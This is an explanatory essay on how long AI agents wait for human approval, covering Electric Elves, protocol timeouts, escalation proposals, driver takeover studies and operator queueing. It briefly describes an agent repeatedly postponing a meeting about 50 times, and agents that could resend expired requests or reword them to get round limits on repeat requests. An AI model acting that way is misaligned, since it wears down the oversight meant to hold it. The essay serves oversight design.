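The formula needs the wait cost and the decision qualities in the same units, and people may disagree about how to convert them. When Friday waits for its user, the colleagues in the meeting room lose time. If it wrongly cancels the meeting, the organiser may suffer most. The designers of Electric Elves had to decide how many minutes of other people's time were as bad as one mistaken cancellation. For an air-defence crew, the comparison would be between the life of a friendly pilot and the lives of people in a missile's path.

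Sometimes the exact figure doesn't matter much. Scerri and colleagues varied the costs in Friday's planner and found that small changes around their chosen values made little difference. Elsewhere in the range, the plans changed sharply, especially when they varied the value of a meeting without the user. In the 12-minute example, doubling the wait cost halves the window. A designer can run this kind of test before the system goes into use. Two reasonable people whose costs lead to windows of ten and twelve minutes needn't settle their disagreement, but if one gets two minutes and the other an hour, someone with the authority has to choose.

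A more basic objection is that permission shouldn't be weighed against other factors. If the shop's agent treats breaking the approval rule as one more penalty in its calculation, enough failed payments will always outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also scores an assistant's actions by weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as interruption, mistakes and lost privacy, but it requires that no benefit, however large, can replace authorisation.

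Electric Elves could already enforce such limits. Users could forbid Friday from taking certain actions in certain circumstances, regardless of the calculation's result. Some banned it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask before taking certain actions. The planner then chose the best remaining plan. When the researchers combined ten rules from all the users, the rules eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in one version of the plan, which still left Friday with many choices. No single user supplied that many rules.

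The shop could likewise let the agent calculate how long to wait before switching to the backup payment company, which the operator has already approved. For the fix itself, the agent could calculate how long to wait for the operator before calling her deputy, but it would still need one of them to approve the fix.

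## Extending the window and setting a maximum

One of the Electric Elves agents delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, or about four hours in all. Scerri and colleagues list this among the failures of the system's first version. The agent correctly applied a rule it had learned from its user, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else due at the meeting. Any one delay would have been reasonable, but the agent did not factor in how many had come before.

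### Waiting longer and buying time

An agent can give a person more time to answer by waiting longer or by changing the situation so that waiting does less harm. If the shop's agent just waits ten more minutes for the operator, payments keep failing for ten more minutes. If Friday moved a three o'clock meeting to 3:15, the other attendees didn't have to sit in the meeting room while Friday's user decided whether to come, but they did have to rearrange their afternoon.

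Scerri and colleagues model this second kind of extension by turning back the clock used to calculate the harm from waiting. After a 15-minute postponement, the harm at three o'clock grows only as fast as it did at 2:45. The harm already done still counts, and the model immediately adds the harm caused by the postponement itself. In their office, that added harm varied about tenfold, from moving a small informal meeting to moving a full lecture at five o'clock on a Friday.

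The two kinds differ greatly in the invented example from the calculation of waiting times, where the person's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 4, and the best window is 12 minutes. Suppose the person still hasn't answered at minute 12. There is a 70% chance that she will answer in the next six minutes, which gains 4.2 on average. Waiting those six minutes loses 5.0 on average if the clock isn't turned back, so the agent should act now. If the agent can turn the clock back from 12 minutes to six, the same wait loses only 2.9, and the extension is worth about 1.25 before subtracting what the agent gives up to get it.

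### When an extension pays

Lemma 2 in the paper gives a general test. Adding an extension improves a plan if

∫ p(t) × W(t) dt − ∫ p(t) × Wₑ(t) dt > c

p(t) is again the chance of an answer at each moment, W(t) is the wait cost without the extension, Wₑ(t) is the wait cost with it, and c is the cost of the extension. The extension must reduce the wait cost by more than c on average.

The test compares two versions of the same plan, so a designer has to choose that plan carefully. In the example, turning the clock back saves about 2.1 for an agent that already planned to wait until minute 18. An agent that gave up 1.5 to do this would pass the test but still do worse than one that acted at minute 12.

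Extensions are worth most at moderate response rates. If the person in the example takes ten minutes to answer on average, turning the clock back at minute 12 is worth nothing, because she is too unlikely to answer in the extra time. It is worth 1.8 if she takes four minutes on average, but only 0.6 if she takes one minute, because she would probably answer very soon without the extension.

Extending the window may be worthwhile only under narrow conditions. For the six combinations of meeting and location described earlier, Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of asking, postponing the meeting and then acting. Postponing improved on asking and then acting in only one case, raising the value from 41.9 to 42.05. It lowered the value most for the large meeting with the user away from the department, from 14.6 to 7.7.

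In four of the six cases, Friday's full planner nevertheless postponed the meeting twice before asking. Unlike the simpler model, it allowed for users moving around, so it could use the extra time to gather more information.

Extending the window early can also add more value. In the invented example, turning the clock back at minute six is worth about 2.5, twice as much as at minute 12, because it reduces the loss from every minute that follows. The agent would do so more often at minute six, when 30% of requests are still unanswered, than at minute 12, when 9% are. Even after subtracting 1 for each extension, extending at minute six adds about 0.44 to the value of an average request, compared with 0.02 at minute 12.

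### How many extensions

Suppose each extension carries a penalty of 1, and the agent considers extending whenever its clock reaches 12 minutes. Extending yields an average net gain of 0.25, so the agent extends. If the person is still silent six minutes later, the clock reads 12 again and the calculation is unchanged, so the agent extends again. The same happens with any constant penalty below about 1.25. The agent could delay a decision 50 times, calculating correctly each time, because the calculation assumes that the penalty never rises and that the person is still there.

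The penalty for extending the window usually rises with each extension. A third postponement annoys people more than the first, so Scerri and colleagues let the penalty depend on how many extensions the agent has already used. If the penalty starts at 0.4 and doubles each time, the agent in the example extends twice, at 0.4 and 0.8, and declines a third extension at 1.6.

The best number of extensions depends on the harm from waiting, the response rate and the decision quality. According to Lemma 3, any number can be best under some combination of the three. Even at a constant price, a second extension can be worth less than the first. If the harm from waiting grows exponentially, the first extension slows that growth, so the second has less harm left to prevent. Once the final deadline has passed and no further harm can build up, an extension is worth nothing.

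Friday's planner used both a rising penalty for postponing a meeting and a hard limit on postponements. The penalty depended on how many times the meeting had already been postponed, how many people were attending, how long the delay was and how soon the meeting was. A fourth postponement had an infinite penalty, which in effect forbade it. The hard limit was useful because other penalties can outweigh a high one. When the researchers heavily penalized keeping people waiting in the meeting room, the planner chose a third postponement more often, though this normally carried a very high penalty, but it could never choose a fourth.

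Penalizing extensions also makes the system use its fallback sooner. As the researchers increased the penalty for postponing, Friday postponed less and more often told the team that its user wasn't coming, which gave the user less time to arrive. A designer who limits extensions should therefore check that the fallback is tolerable.

If the agent needs more time, it should usually ask for enough at once. In the example, turning the clock back by 12 minutes in one step is worth about 3.7, while two six-minute steps, each taken when the previous time runs out, are together worth about 1.6. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday avoided a repeat of the 50 delays by choosing one large postponement over many small ones, although the large one may also have a greater downside.

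With each extension that passes without an answer, the agent has less reason to assume the person is still there. Someone who takes five minutes on average to answer would stay silent through five six-minute extensions only about once in 400 times. Suppose that when the agent sends the request, it assumes a 10% chance that she has already left. After 12 minutes of silence, that chance has risen to 55%, and adding six minutes to the window has no benefit, even if the extension carries no penalty. An agent that updated its estimate this way would need some sign that she was present before it granted any extension.

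### Progress reports and people

The Model Context Protocol's rule about progress reports has the same structure. Software can restart the clock but should still enforce a maximum. The protocol's *Lifecycle* (March 2025) already included this rule, and its current *Cancellation* page repeats it and also recommends letting developers set the timeout for each request separately.

Whether the rule protects a person who is thinking depends on the version. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that under the older versions, a tool could ask the user a question in the middle of a job, and the original request stayed active until the user answered. That request could therefore time out while the user was reading.

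Progress reports were a poor way to prevent this. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Progress* page, a report needs little more than a number that rises each time, and the tool can send reports at any frequency. A tool that is waiting for a person can therefore keep sending them all night, even if nobody is there to answer. The reports show that the tool is running, which is useful only when the tool, rather than a person, is doing the work.

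Some programs also ignored progress reports. In the forum thread *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*, Cursor's staff confirmed that Cursor never switched on the option to restart the timeout when a report arrives. In another thread, *Custom MCP Server timed out time is extremely short*, a user whose tool asked people for input wanted a nine-minute timeout. The reply acknowledged that the time allowed for waiting on the user was too short.

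The version of the protocol dated 28 July 2026 removed the problem by ending the request. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a tool that needs an answer ends its reply with a question and, usually, a sealed record of the job's progress. The user's program asks the user the question, then sends the answer and any record in a new request, and the tool continues from there. Long-running tasks work similarly, according to the Model Context Protocol. The task waits in a state that shows it needs input, and the program submits the answer separately.

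No request is open while the user thinks, so neither the timeout nor the recommended maximum applies to the user. The protocol now sets no maximum time for a person to answer, and it lets a tool ask again as many times as it needs to.

The protocol recommends that the sealed record expire after a short time, so that nobody can reuse an old approval. This expiry time can accidentally become a response window. In *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, Caldeira (2026) demonstrates the new method with an agent that tries to delete a table from a live database, using a record that lasts five minutes. If the person approves after six minutes, the tool rejects the approval and deletes nothing. That is safe, but someone who spent that time reading carefully has to start again and may not know why. Caldeira also advises limiting how many times a tool can request input, so that a faulty tool can't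 keep prompting the user forever.

The older arrangement is still in use. According to AWS's documentation for its gateway, which connects agents to tools, requests for form entries stay open while a response is pending, so the timeout and the maximum still matter for them.

An approval box and the AI waiting for its answer can also have different timeouts. Portel's *Native Dialog Timeout & Retry Mechanism* describes a box that stayed on the screen for 300 seconds, while the AI stopped waiting after 30 to 60. A user who clicked "Approve" at 90 seconds was too late, but nothing on the screen showed it. The fix shortened the box's window to 45 seconds and added retries. Lengthening the window would have made the problem worse, because an approval only counted if it arrived before the shorter timeout ended.

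### Counting attempts

Another way to limit the total wait is to fix the number of attempts and the length of each. OpenIntent, a protocol for coordinating AI agents, originally had the system ask only once (*RFC-0025*, 2026). The system then waited for a set time before applying the fallback, or waited indefinitely if the developer set no time. A day later, *RFC-0026* (2026) added reminders, on the grounds that one missed chat message shouldn't lead straight to a refusal.

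When the system sends reminders, the total window is the interval between them multiplied by the number of attempts. In OpenIntent's example, an agent needs a person to approve a compliance review and makes up to three attempts, an hour apart. The first is a chat message, the second is an e-mail, and the third would page a supervisor. The fallback would apply after three hours. The person answers after 90 minutes, half an hour after the e-mail. With a single one-hour window, the system would have applied the fallback before the answer arrived.

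A sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, uses the same arithmetic on a much smaller scale. Before the agent can make a simulated share purchase, the user has five attempts of five seconds each to type yes or no. Typing no refuses the purchase immediately, and five unanswered attempts also count as a refusal. The times are short because the program is for live demonstrations.

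Each of OpenIntent's attempts can use a different channel or reach a different person, which can raise the response rate as well as lengthen the wait. The sample repeats the same question on the same screen, so for a user who has left the room, five attempts of five seconds are no better than one of 25 seconds. Reminders also take up attention, which matters more when a person receives many of them.

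A reminder can leave the earlier request valid. OpenIntent keeps the same identifier throughout, so the person can answer the original chat message after receiving the e-mail. The system accepts only the first answer, so the operator and the supervisor can't both decide.

### The argument over a fixed maximum

A fixed maximum makes a system more predictable. OpenIntent records when the total wait will end, so anyone planning the next stage of a job can see by when they will have an answer or the fallback at the latest. An auditor can also easily check whether each request closed on time. If the agent instead recalculates the deadline as it goes, the auditor has to reconstruct the information the agent had about costs and response rates at each extension.

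A maximum also protects against anyone who keeps extending the window, such as an agent with a bad estimate or a person putting off an unpleasant decision. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a standard under which the system blocks every change to an item while a decision about it is pending. Sato warns that anyone who can trigger such requests can hold up the work. A longer window lets each request hold it up for longer.

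To give this protection, the limit has to apply to the whole decision, not just to one request. Otherwise, an agent could let a request expire and send another. The Agent Framework sample also limits how many rounds of approval the agent can start for each user instruction, and once the user refuses a request or it times out, the program refuses the rest. Sato's proposal limits repeated requests to clarify a goal. One of the two tests it permits treats a request as new only if at least 30% of the wording has changed. A language model can easily reword a request that much, so comparing the agent's proposed actions would be safer.

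The main argument against a fixed maximum is that it can cut off someone who is about to answer. Suppose the person in the 12-minute example opens the request just as the window closes, and people who have started reading take three more minutes on average to answer. If the system acts at that moment instead of waiting, it loses about 1.6, or roughly a quarter of the advantage of having her decide.

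A fixed maximum also doesn't adjust to circumstances. Forty minutes of failed payments could cost the shop a lot on the busiest day of the year and very little at four in the morning. If the agent knows the cost of waiting and the response rate, it can choose a better limit for each case than any fixed maximum.

But the maximum matters most when the agent is wrong about those quantities, as with the 50 delays. The agent can still calculate a window for each request, subject to a maximum high enough that it rarely applies. For the quicker operator in the example, a maximum of 24 minutes is twice the best window, and fewer than 1% of requests would still be unanswered by then. Such a limit prevents the worst results of a wrong calculation and does little harm when the calculation is right.

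Cutting someone off also does less harm if her late answer still counts, for instance if the shop's agent has switched to the backup payment company but left the question about the fix open. This doesn't work for an interceptor missile or a bid due at five o'clock, because the fallback is final.

### What should earn more time

An extension that holds up the work for its full length makes sense when something has made an answer more likely. The best evidence is a message in which the person asks for more time, because she knows whether she is working on the request. Typing is also good evidence. Opening the request is weaker evidence, and a progress report from the tool is not evidence about the person.

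Past records can show how much each sign should extend the window. Suppose again that the person opens the request at minute 12 and that readers take three more minutes on average. If she is certainly reading, waiting another minute brings an expected gain of 2 and a loss of 1.2. The agent should keep waiting, and the stopping rule now gives a limit of 20 minutes. If half of the people who open a request leave without answering, the expected gain is only 1, and the agent should act. The break-even point is when 60% of the people who open a request go on to answer it. A designer can estimate this share from past records.

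Each sign that the user is present should extend the window by a limited amount. Claude Code's optional timer runs only while the question is untouched, so a user who presses one key and then leaves can turn a 60-second window into an unlimited wait. A better design would stop the timer while the user is typing and start it again when the typing stops, up to a maximum.

New information can also justify an extension, because the person has more to read. In Sato's proposal, if a second problem arises with the same item while a request is pending, the system adds it to the existing request and sends the updated version to the same person. The system may extend the deadline by a number of seconds that the designer set in advance, but it doesn't restart the clock, so a stream of small updates can't keep restoring the full window.

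### Who may grant an extension

Sato lets the person who has to decide ask for more time once per request. She must say how much she wants and why. The extra time can't exceed her original window, so a 15-minute window can become at most 30 minutes unless new information adds to it. The system should remind her when a fifth of the extended time remains. If she still doesn't answer, the request can pass to the next person on a list, who has a separate window and can also ask for more time once.

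This suits the shop because the operator, unlike the agent, knows that she needs to call the bank. But the total wait grows with the number of people on the list. If the operator and her deputy each have 15 minutes and both use their extension, the wait lasts about an hour, which exceeds the shop's maximum of 40 minutes. The shop would need to enforce that maximum separately.

If nobody has answered by the end of the list, Sato recommends suspending the item. It then stays suspended until someone intervenes by hand, so the wait no longer has a time limit. This may be right for a booking or a payment, but someone has to be responsible for checking the suspended items. The proposal is Sato's individual submission and not an adopted standard, so these rules show how a designer might divide the authority rather than how existing systems work.

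People inconvenienced by a delay may also deserve a say in it. Friday could postpone a meeting on its own, and its user could request a postponement through a dialog box, but the inconvenience fell on everyone else. Scerri and colleagues dealt with this by counting the other attendees' time against a delay. In the joint bid, only the client who set the five o'clock deadline can move it, not the agent or the director, and the agent should ask early if it expects to need more time.

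An agent should have less freedom to extend a window than the person it is asking. It can send a reminder or use an extension that someone approved in advance, but another part of the system should run the timer. Sato assigns this job to separate software that the agent can't switch off. Caldeira's advice for tools follows the same principle. The user's program counts how often a tool has asked, and the tool can't control the count.

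### Who sets the maximum

Whoever is responsible for the system should set the maximum, and other people should be able to shorten it but not lengthen it. OpenIntent, by contrast, has a default number of reminder attempts and a default interval, which a developer can override for one agent and again in the code for a single request. This is sensible for choosing a suitable window, but if a company sets three attempts an hour apart as its limit, a developer can write ten into one request and extend the wait to ten hours.

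OpenIntent has a stricter rule for deadlines. An organisation can group related jobs into a portfolio with a deadline. If the deadline arrives while a job is waiting for an answer, the system abandons the job without running its chosen fallback, whatever the job's own settings are. The deadline therefore sets a firm maximum on the wait, but a designer who wants a particular fallback has to arrange for it to happen earlier.

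Sato's proposal similarly ends a wait early if the larger task has failed or someone has suspended it. The system then cancels the outstanding notices and tells the people who received them. Without this rule, someone could carefully approve an action that no longer had a purpose.

### Working out the number

Where there is a real deadline, the designer can work backwards from it. Suppose the joint bid is due at five o'clock, submitting it takes five minutes, and the director's deputy needs half an hour to read the figures. The director's window has to close by 4:25. If the agent sends the request at three o'clock, the director can have at most 85 minutes, including any extensions. For the same reason, a self-driving car asks its driver early enough to leave room to stop.

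The next step is to compare this 85-minute maximum with the slow end of the director's measured response times. If 95% of the director's answers arrive within an hour, 85 minutes is enough. If it takes two hours for 95% to arrive, raising the maximum would use up the time the deputy needs, so the agent should send the request by 2:25 or go to the deputy sooner.

The average response time is a poor guide to how long the slowest answers take. If the response rate is constant, it takes about three times the average to receive 95% of the answers. For the Electric Elves users, that would be about 15 minutes for a question on a workstation, three hours for one on a handheld device and six days for a decision about giving a talk. A single maximum would be far too long for the workstation question or far too short for the decision about the talk. As with the response rate, the records must include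 the requests that nobody answered.

The shop has no fixed deadline, so its maximum wait should depend on how long the slower answers take. Once most of the answers that will ever come have arrived, waiting longer mainly adds failed payments. Suppose 95% of the operator's answers arrive within 25 minutes and 95% of the deputy's within 15. Together, these times support the shop's maximum of 40 minutes, although the calculated window should normally end well before then.

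If forty minutes of failed payments would do more harm than the shop can accept, it should set a shorter maximum, even though some useful answers will then arrive too late.

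## How long people take to answer, and what load does to it

A timeout has to allow for slow answers as well as average ones. Researchers have measured response times most often in drivers, who deal with one request at a time and usually respond within seconds. People who supervise many machines often take longer because they have to divide their attention among requests.

### Drivers taking over

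*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Each experiment measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or the appearance of a hazard. The 520 group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the variation depends on how urgent the situation was. Groups in the most urgent situations, usually with no more than eight seconds before a collision, averaged 2.25 seconds. Those in the least urgent averaged 3.95 seconds, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they want to. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before taking the wheel.

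The length of the response window therefore affects the response times that a designer measures. A company that tests a five-second window and then adopts a 15-second one should expect slower answers. But drivers usually use only a small part of the extra time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which the average response took about two seconds with a three-second window and about three seconds with a 15-second one.

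Drivers who were holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to respond on average, according to Zhang and colleagues. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound than to a purely visual request, although only a few experiments compared the two. They were also about a second faster on their second takeover. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so the published averages probably underestimate how long an owner would take after months without a takeover request.

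### The slow end

Drivers who never responded usually don't appear in these averages, because they have no response time to record. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how long a window is safe, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They also found that response times varied more in groups with slower averages, so a condition that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more.

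Most experiments put drivers in a hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied ordinary handovers instead, such as those before a planned motorway exit. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph, once while watching the automation and once while reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a symbol asked them to take control or hand it back, and they had instructions to do so only when they felt safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the range of times for taking control:

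| Driver's activity | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the automation | 2.0 s | 4.6 s | 25.8 s |
| Reading a magazine | 3.2 s | 6.1 s | 21.0 s |

A timeout equal to the median response time would cut off half of the answers. Even the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation No. 157 would have been too short for the slowest driver in each condition. But these drivers had no deadline, and some would surely have responded faster if the car had been about to stop.

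According to the thesis, designers should plan for the range of drivers, and equipment designers have traditionally tried to fit the middle 90% of people. That convention is too lenient for takeovers, though it may suit a car seat. If a fleet sends 1,000 takeover requests a day and the slowest 5% of drivers miss the deadline, 50 cars a day will start an unnecessary stop.

Liang and colleagues propose setting a separate window for each request by predicting the driver's response time and adding a buffer. They compared the windows that ten experiments recommended with the drivers' average response times and found an average difference of six seconds. They suggest a buffer of two to three times the response time, so a driver likely to take three seconds would get a window of nine to twelve seconds. This is a reasonable starting point, but the experiments had different standards for a good window,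 and the calculation uses average drivers rather than slow ones. A longer buffer isn't always safer, because a driver who gets a request very early may take it for a false alarm.

A takeover also continues after the driver's first movement. A vehicle-safety conference paper by Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely.

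### Answers from the office

Electric Elves is one of the few office systems with published response times. Its users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days for a decision about giving a talk. These averages vary far more than drivers' response times, because an office worker may be away from her desk or want to check her diary first.

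In 2000, the system's users carried Palm VII organisers and early internet phones. People with modern phones would probably see a request sooner, but it would arrive among many more messages.

As of 2026, there seem to be no comparable published figures for people approving the actions of AI agents, so the timers of one, five or ten minutes in current products are hard to justify from public evidence. The companies that make these products could easily measure the delays, because their software can record when it sent a request and when the answer arrived. The most useful figures would be how long the slowest answers took and what share of requests nobody answered, separated by whether the person had opened the request.

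### Remote help for driverless cars

Remote assistance resembles supervising many software agents, because a few people help many machines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

How busy these people are depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes, as well as on the ratio. If each request took one minute, 70 people who were busy 70% of the time could deal with 49 requests a minute, or about one per car per hour. They would be nearly idle if each car asked only once a day, and overloaded if it asked at every junction.

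In February 2026 Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven American operators of automated vehicles, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that their replies showed large differences in response times, but that none of the companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervened. Without that figure, outsiders can't estimate the staff's utilisation or how close a company is to having long queues.

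Senator Markey's office also found that the connection delay between car and helper differed between companies, and concluded that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was dangerous. A slow connection lengthens every response. A shortage of staff is a separate problem, since even with an excellent network a car may have to wait if all the helpers are busy.

### Three sources of delay

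*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divides the time a drone waits for its operator into three parts. Handling time is how long she takes to deal with the drone, including the time she takes to recall what it was doing. Queueing time is how long the drone waits while she deals with others. The third part is how long it waits because she hasn't noticed that it needs her.

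These delays limit how many machines one person can supervise. Suppose a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. An operator who moved from drone to drone without losing any time could supervise ten. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of several similar drones, taking the delays into account reduced the predicted number by up to 67%. Failing to notice that a drone needed attention was the largest cause.

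In a test of a highly automated system that used management by exception, or a veto rule, operators had less to do, which should have reduced handling and queueing times. But noticing problems late still cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36%.

An explicit request helps with this problem. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) built a virtual listener that chats with people and let a remote operator take over its side of the conversation. In early trials, operators had to judge for themselves when to step in, and nearly half never did, even during long silences. Some may have noticed the trouble but felt it was rude to interrupt. The researchers then added prompts for the operator to take over, each with a reason, such as the user having been silent for more than four seconds.

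### A queue with one-minute requests

A simple model shows how handling and queueing combine. Suppose the shop's operator is at her desk and answers requests from many agents, one at a time, in the order they arrive. They arrive at random and take her a minute each on average, with many short ones and a few long ones. Her average response time, from the arrival of a request to her answer, is

handling time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

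If a person who takes an average of one minute to answer a request is busy half of the time, the average request waits one minute before she starts on it. If she is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine minutes, although she works just as fast.

| Utilisation | Average response | Time by which 95% have an answer | Requests that miss a five-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 8% |
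| 70% | 3.3 minutes | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 61% |

When four requests arrive together, a queue forms even if the operator has enough time overall, because she can't use earlier quiet minutes to answer them. The busier she is, the less spare time she has to clear the backlog.

Raising her utilisation from 80% to 90% doubles her average response time from five minutes to ten, the same change that halved the best window in the earlier calculation. A manager who sees she is idle for a fifth of the day might give her a few more agents to supervise, without realising that this would make every timeout in the system too long.

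Even one agent can keep a person busy if she has to approve many of its actions. If an agent took ten actions a minute and needed approval for 720 in every 10,000, as in OpenAI's snapshot, it would send 0.72 requests a minute. If the user needed a minute to judge each one, the requests would take up 72% of her time.

When ten operators share a queue, the wait is shorter because one of them is likely to become free soon. If each is busy 90% of the time, the average response falls from ten minutes to 1.7, and only 3% of requests miss the five-minute window. This works only if any operator can answer any request, so adding nine people who know nothing about the shop's bank would help little.

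Responses are also faster when requests take similar amounts of time to answer. If every request took exactly one minute, the single operator's average response at 90% utilisation would be 5.5 minutes instead of ten. A request that needs half an hour of study delays everything behind it, so it may help to send such requests to a different person.

### What the simple queue leaves out

The table assumes that requests stay in the queue after their window closes. In most systems they disappear because the agent has used its fallback, so the operator can move on to requests that are still open. Suppose the software removes each request after five minutes, even if the operator is halfway through it. At an arrival rate that would otherwise keep her busy 90% of the time, about 13% of requests expire, compared with the 61% that miss the window if requests stay in the queue. About 8% expire at the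 rate that would keep her busy 70% of the time, and about 4% at the rate for 50%.

The 61% figure is therefore a reason to clear old requests from the queue. If HiveMQ's operators still see those requests on the page, they may spend time on questions the agents have already settled. The software should remove them or at least move them to the bottom of the list.

Reminders and repeated requests have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent always resends an expired request later as a new one. The operator who would have received 0.9 requests a minute now receives about 1.16, and about 23% of them expire. A reminder that keeps the request's place in the queue doesn't add work, but one that the operator has to open and dismiss does.

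People also change how fast they work. If the operator at 90% utilisation cuts her handling time from 60 seconds to 54, her average response time falls from ten minutes to less than five. If fatigue raises her handling time to 66 seconds, the average eventually climbs to almost two hours. Small changes matter this much because she has so little spare time. Many people speed up when they see a long queue, so it grows less than the formula predicts, but they may read each request less carefully.

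Some agents stop work until a person answers their question. Five coding agents that work this way can never have more than five requests in the queue. A slow operator leaves agents idle rather than creating a long queue, so a short queue doesn't prove that she is keeping up.

The assumption of random arrivals fails when many machines run into the same problem at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in which 147,000 automated vehicles in the United States need remote drivers at the same time, and estimates that only 19,072 drivers would be available, or one for almost every eight vehicles. If each vehicle took ten minutes to move, the last ones would wait more than an hour, even if the drivers' utilisation had been very low the day before.

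### Is 70% the limit?

Staffing plans for this kind of work often aim to keep utilisation below about 70%. Some of the evidence comes from *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, in which Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three performance measures and were less aware of what was happening. The researchers concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a serious decline in performance, and suggested that it might apply to other jobs.

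They also noted a similar pattern among air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. This makes it more plausible that people have such a limit. But an experiment with three workloads can't show exactly where the decline begins, and a different task might have a different limit.

In the queue formula, the average response time rises smoothly with utilisation, from 2.5 minutes at 60% to 3.3 at 70% and five at 80%, with no threshold at 70%. Whether 70% is acceptable depends on how long the window is compared with the handling time. At that utilisation, if requests stay in the queue, about 5% miss a five-minute window when each takes 30 seconds to handle, and 47% miss it when each takes two minutes.

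High utilisation can also make people slower to notice things, which the formula ignores. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) had 74 participants supervise a mixed team of simulated vehicles. When participants were busier, vehicles waited longer because of lapses and delays in switching attention. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation made it match the experiment better and predict results for other vehicle teams more accurately.

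The relationship may partly run the other way, because someone who is slow to switch between vehicles may also take longer over each task and so be busier. A manager deciding how many vehicles to assign can still use the prediction, which suggests that response times at high utilisation will rise faster than they would from queueing alone.

A more recent experiment had similar results. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to guide automated vehicles past roadworks, with up to four requests at a time. Operators left requests unattended for the shortest time when they had one and for the longest when they had four. With four, they also differed greatly from one another, so a workload that suits the average operator could be too much for others. Operators with more than one vehicle left requests unattended for longer when they had to specify a trajectory than when they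 planned a path, so a better interface may shorten the wait without extra staff.

The 70% figure is best treated as a reason to check for trouble, and a designer can use it only if utilisation is measured properly. Software can easily record how long a request was open, but it may count an operator as idle while she is phoning the bank or thinking about the previous request. If the records miss a third of her work, an apparent utilisation of 60% is really 90%.

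### Too little to do

The formula assumes that an operator is always waiting for the next request, which becomes less realistic as requests become rarer. If the shop's operator gets one request a day, her utilisation is almost zero and the formula predicts an answer within about a minute, even if she has gone to lunch.

People who stay at their posts can still lose concentration. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report when it made an occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In *Modeling the Impact of Workload in Network Centric Supervisory Control Settings*, Cummings and Nehme (2009) built a similar effect into a simulation by assuming that operators notice problems late when they have too much or too little to do. The 74-participant experiment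 supports the assumption about having too much to do, but the evidence that having too little to do delays answers is weaker.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied low workloads in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best performer scored only 1% below the best and checked the screen at intervals, just often enough to help when necessary.

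Checking at intervals works if the response window is longer than the interval. An operator who looks at her screen every three minutes can meet a ten-minute deadline, but she'll miss most one-minute ones. If answers must come faster, the system has to alert her with a sound or a vibration. Mackworth's participants had to spot a small movement without such an alert, so their results probably overstate how much a bored person would miss with a good alarm. Zhang and colleagues report that in the few driving experiments that tested it, drivers who had their eyes closed before a takeover took only about 1.2 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers with nothing else to do.

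A supervisor who has gone to the canteen still needs time to walk back after the alarm sounds. If she gets few requests, she needs other work that she can do within reach of the alarm and drop quickly. Regular practice should help too, since drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover. Sending her unnecessary requests to keep her alert is a worse idea, because she may start approving requests without reading them.

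### From the laboratory to real work

Nearly all the driving experiments used simulators. To see whether the results apply to real roads, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the test of unhurried takeovers with 12 people driving a Tesla on two English motorways. The median time to take control was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 in the simulator, and the slowest responses took 15.4 and 25.8 seconds respectively.

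The difference may have causes other than the road. The drivers in the Tesla had extra training, and a safety driver sat beside them. They could also take control by braking or steering, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen. The road experiment had only 12 drivers, so it was also less likely to include someone very slow.

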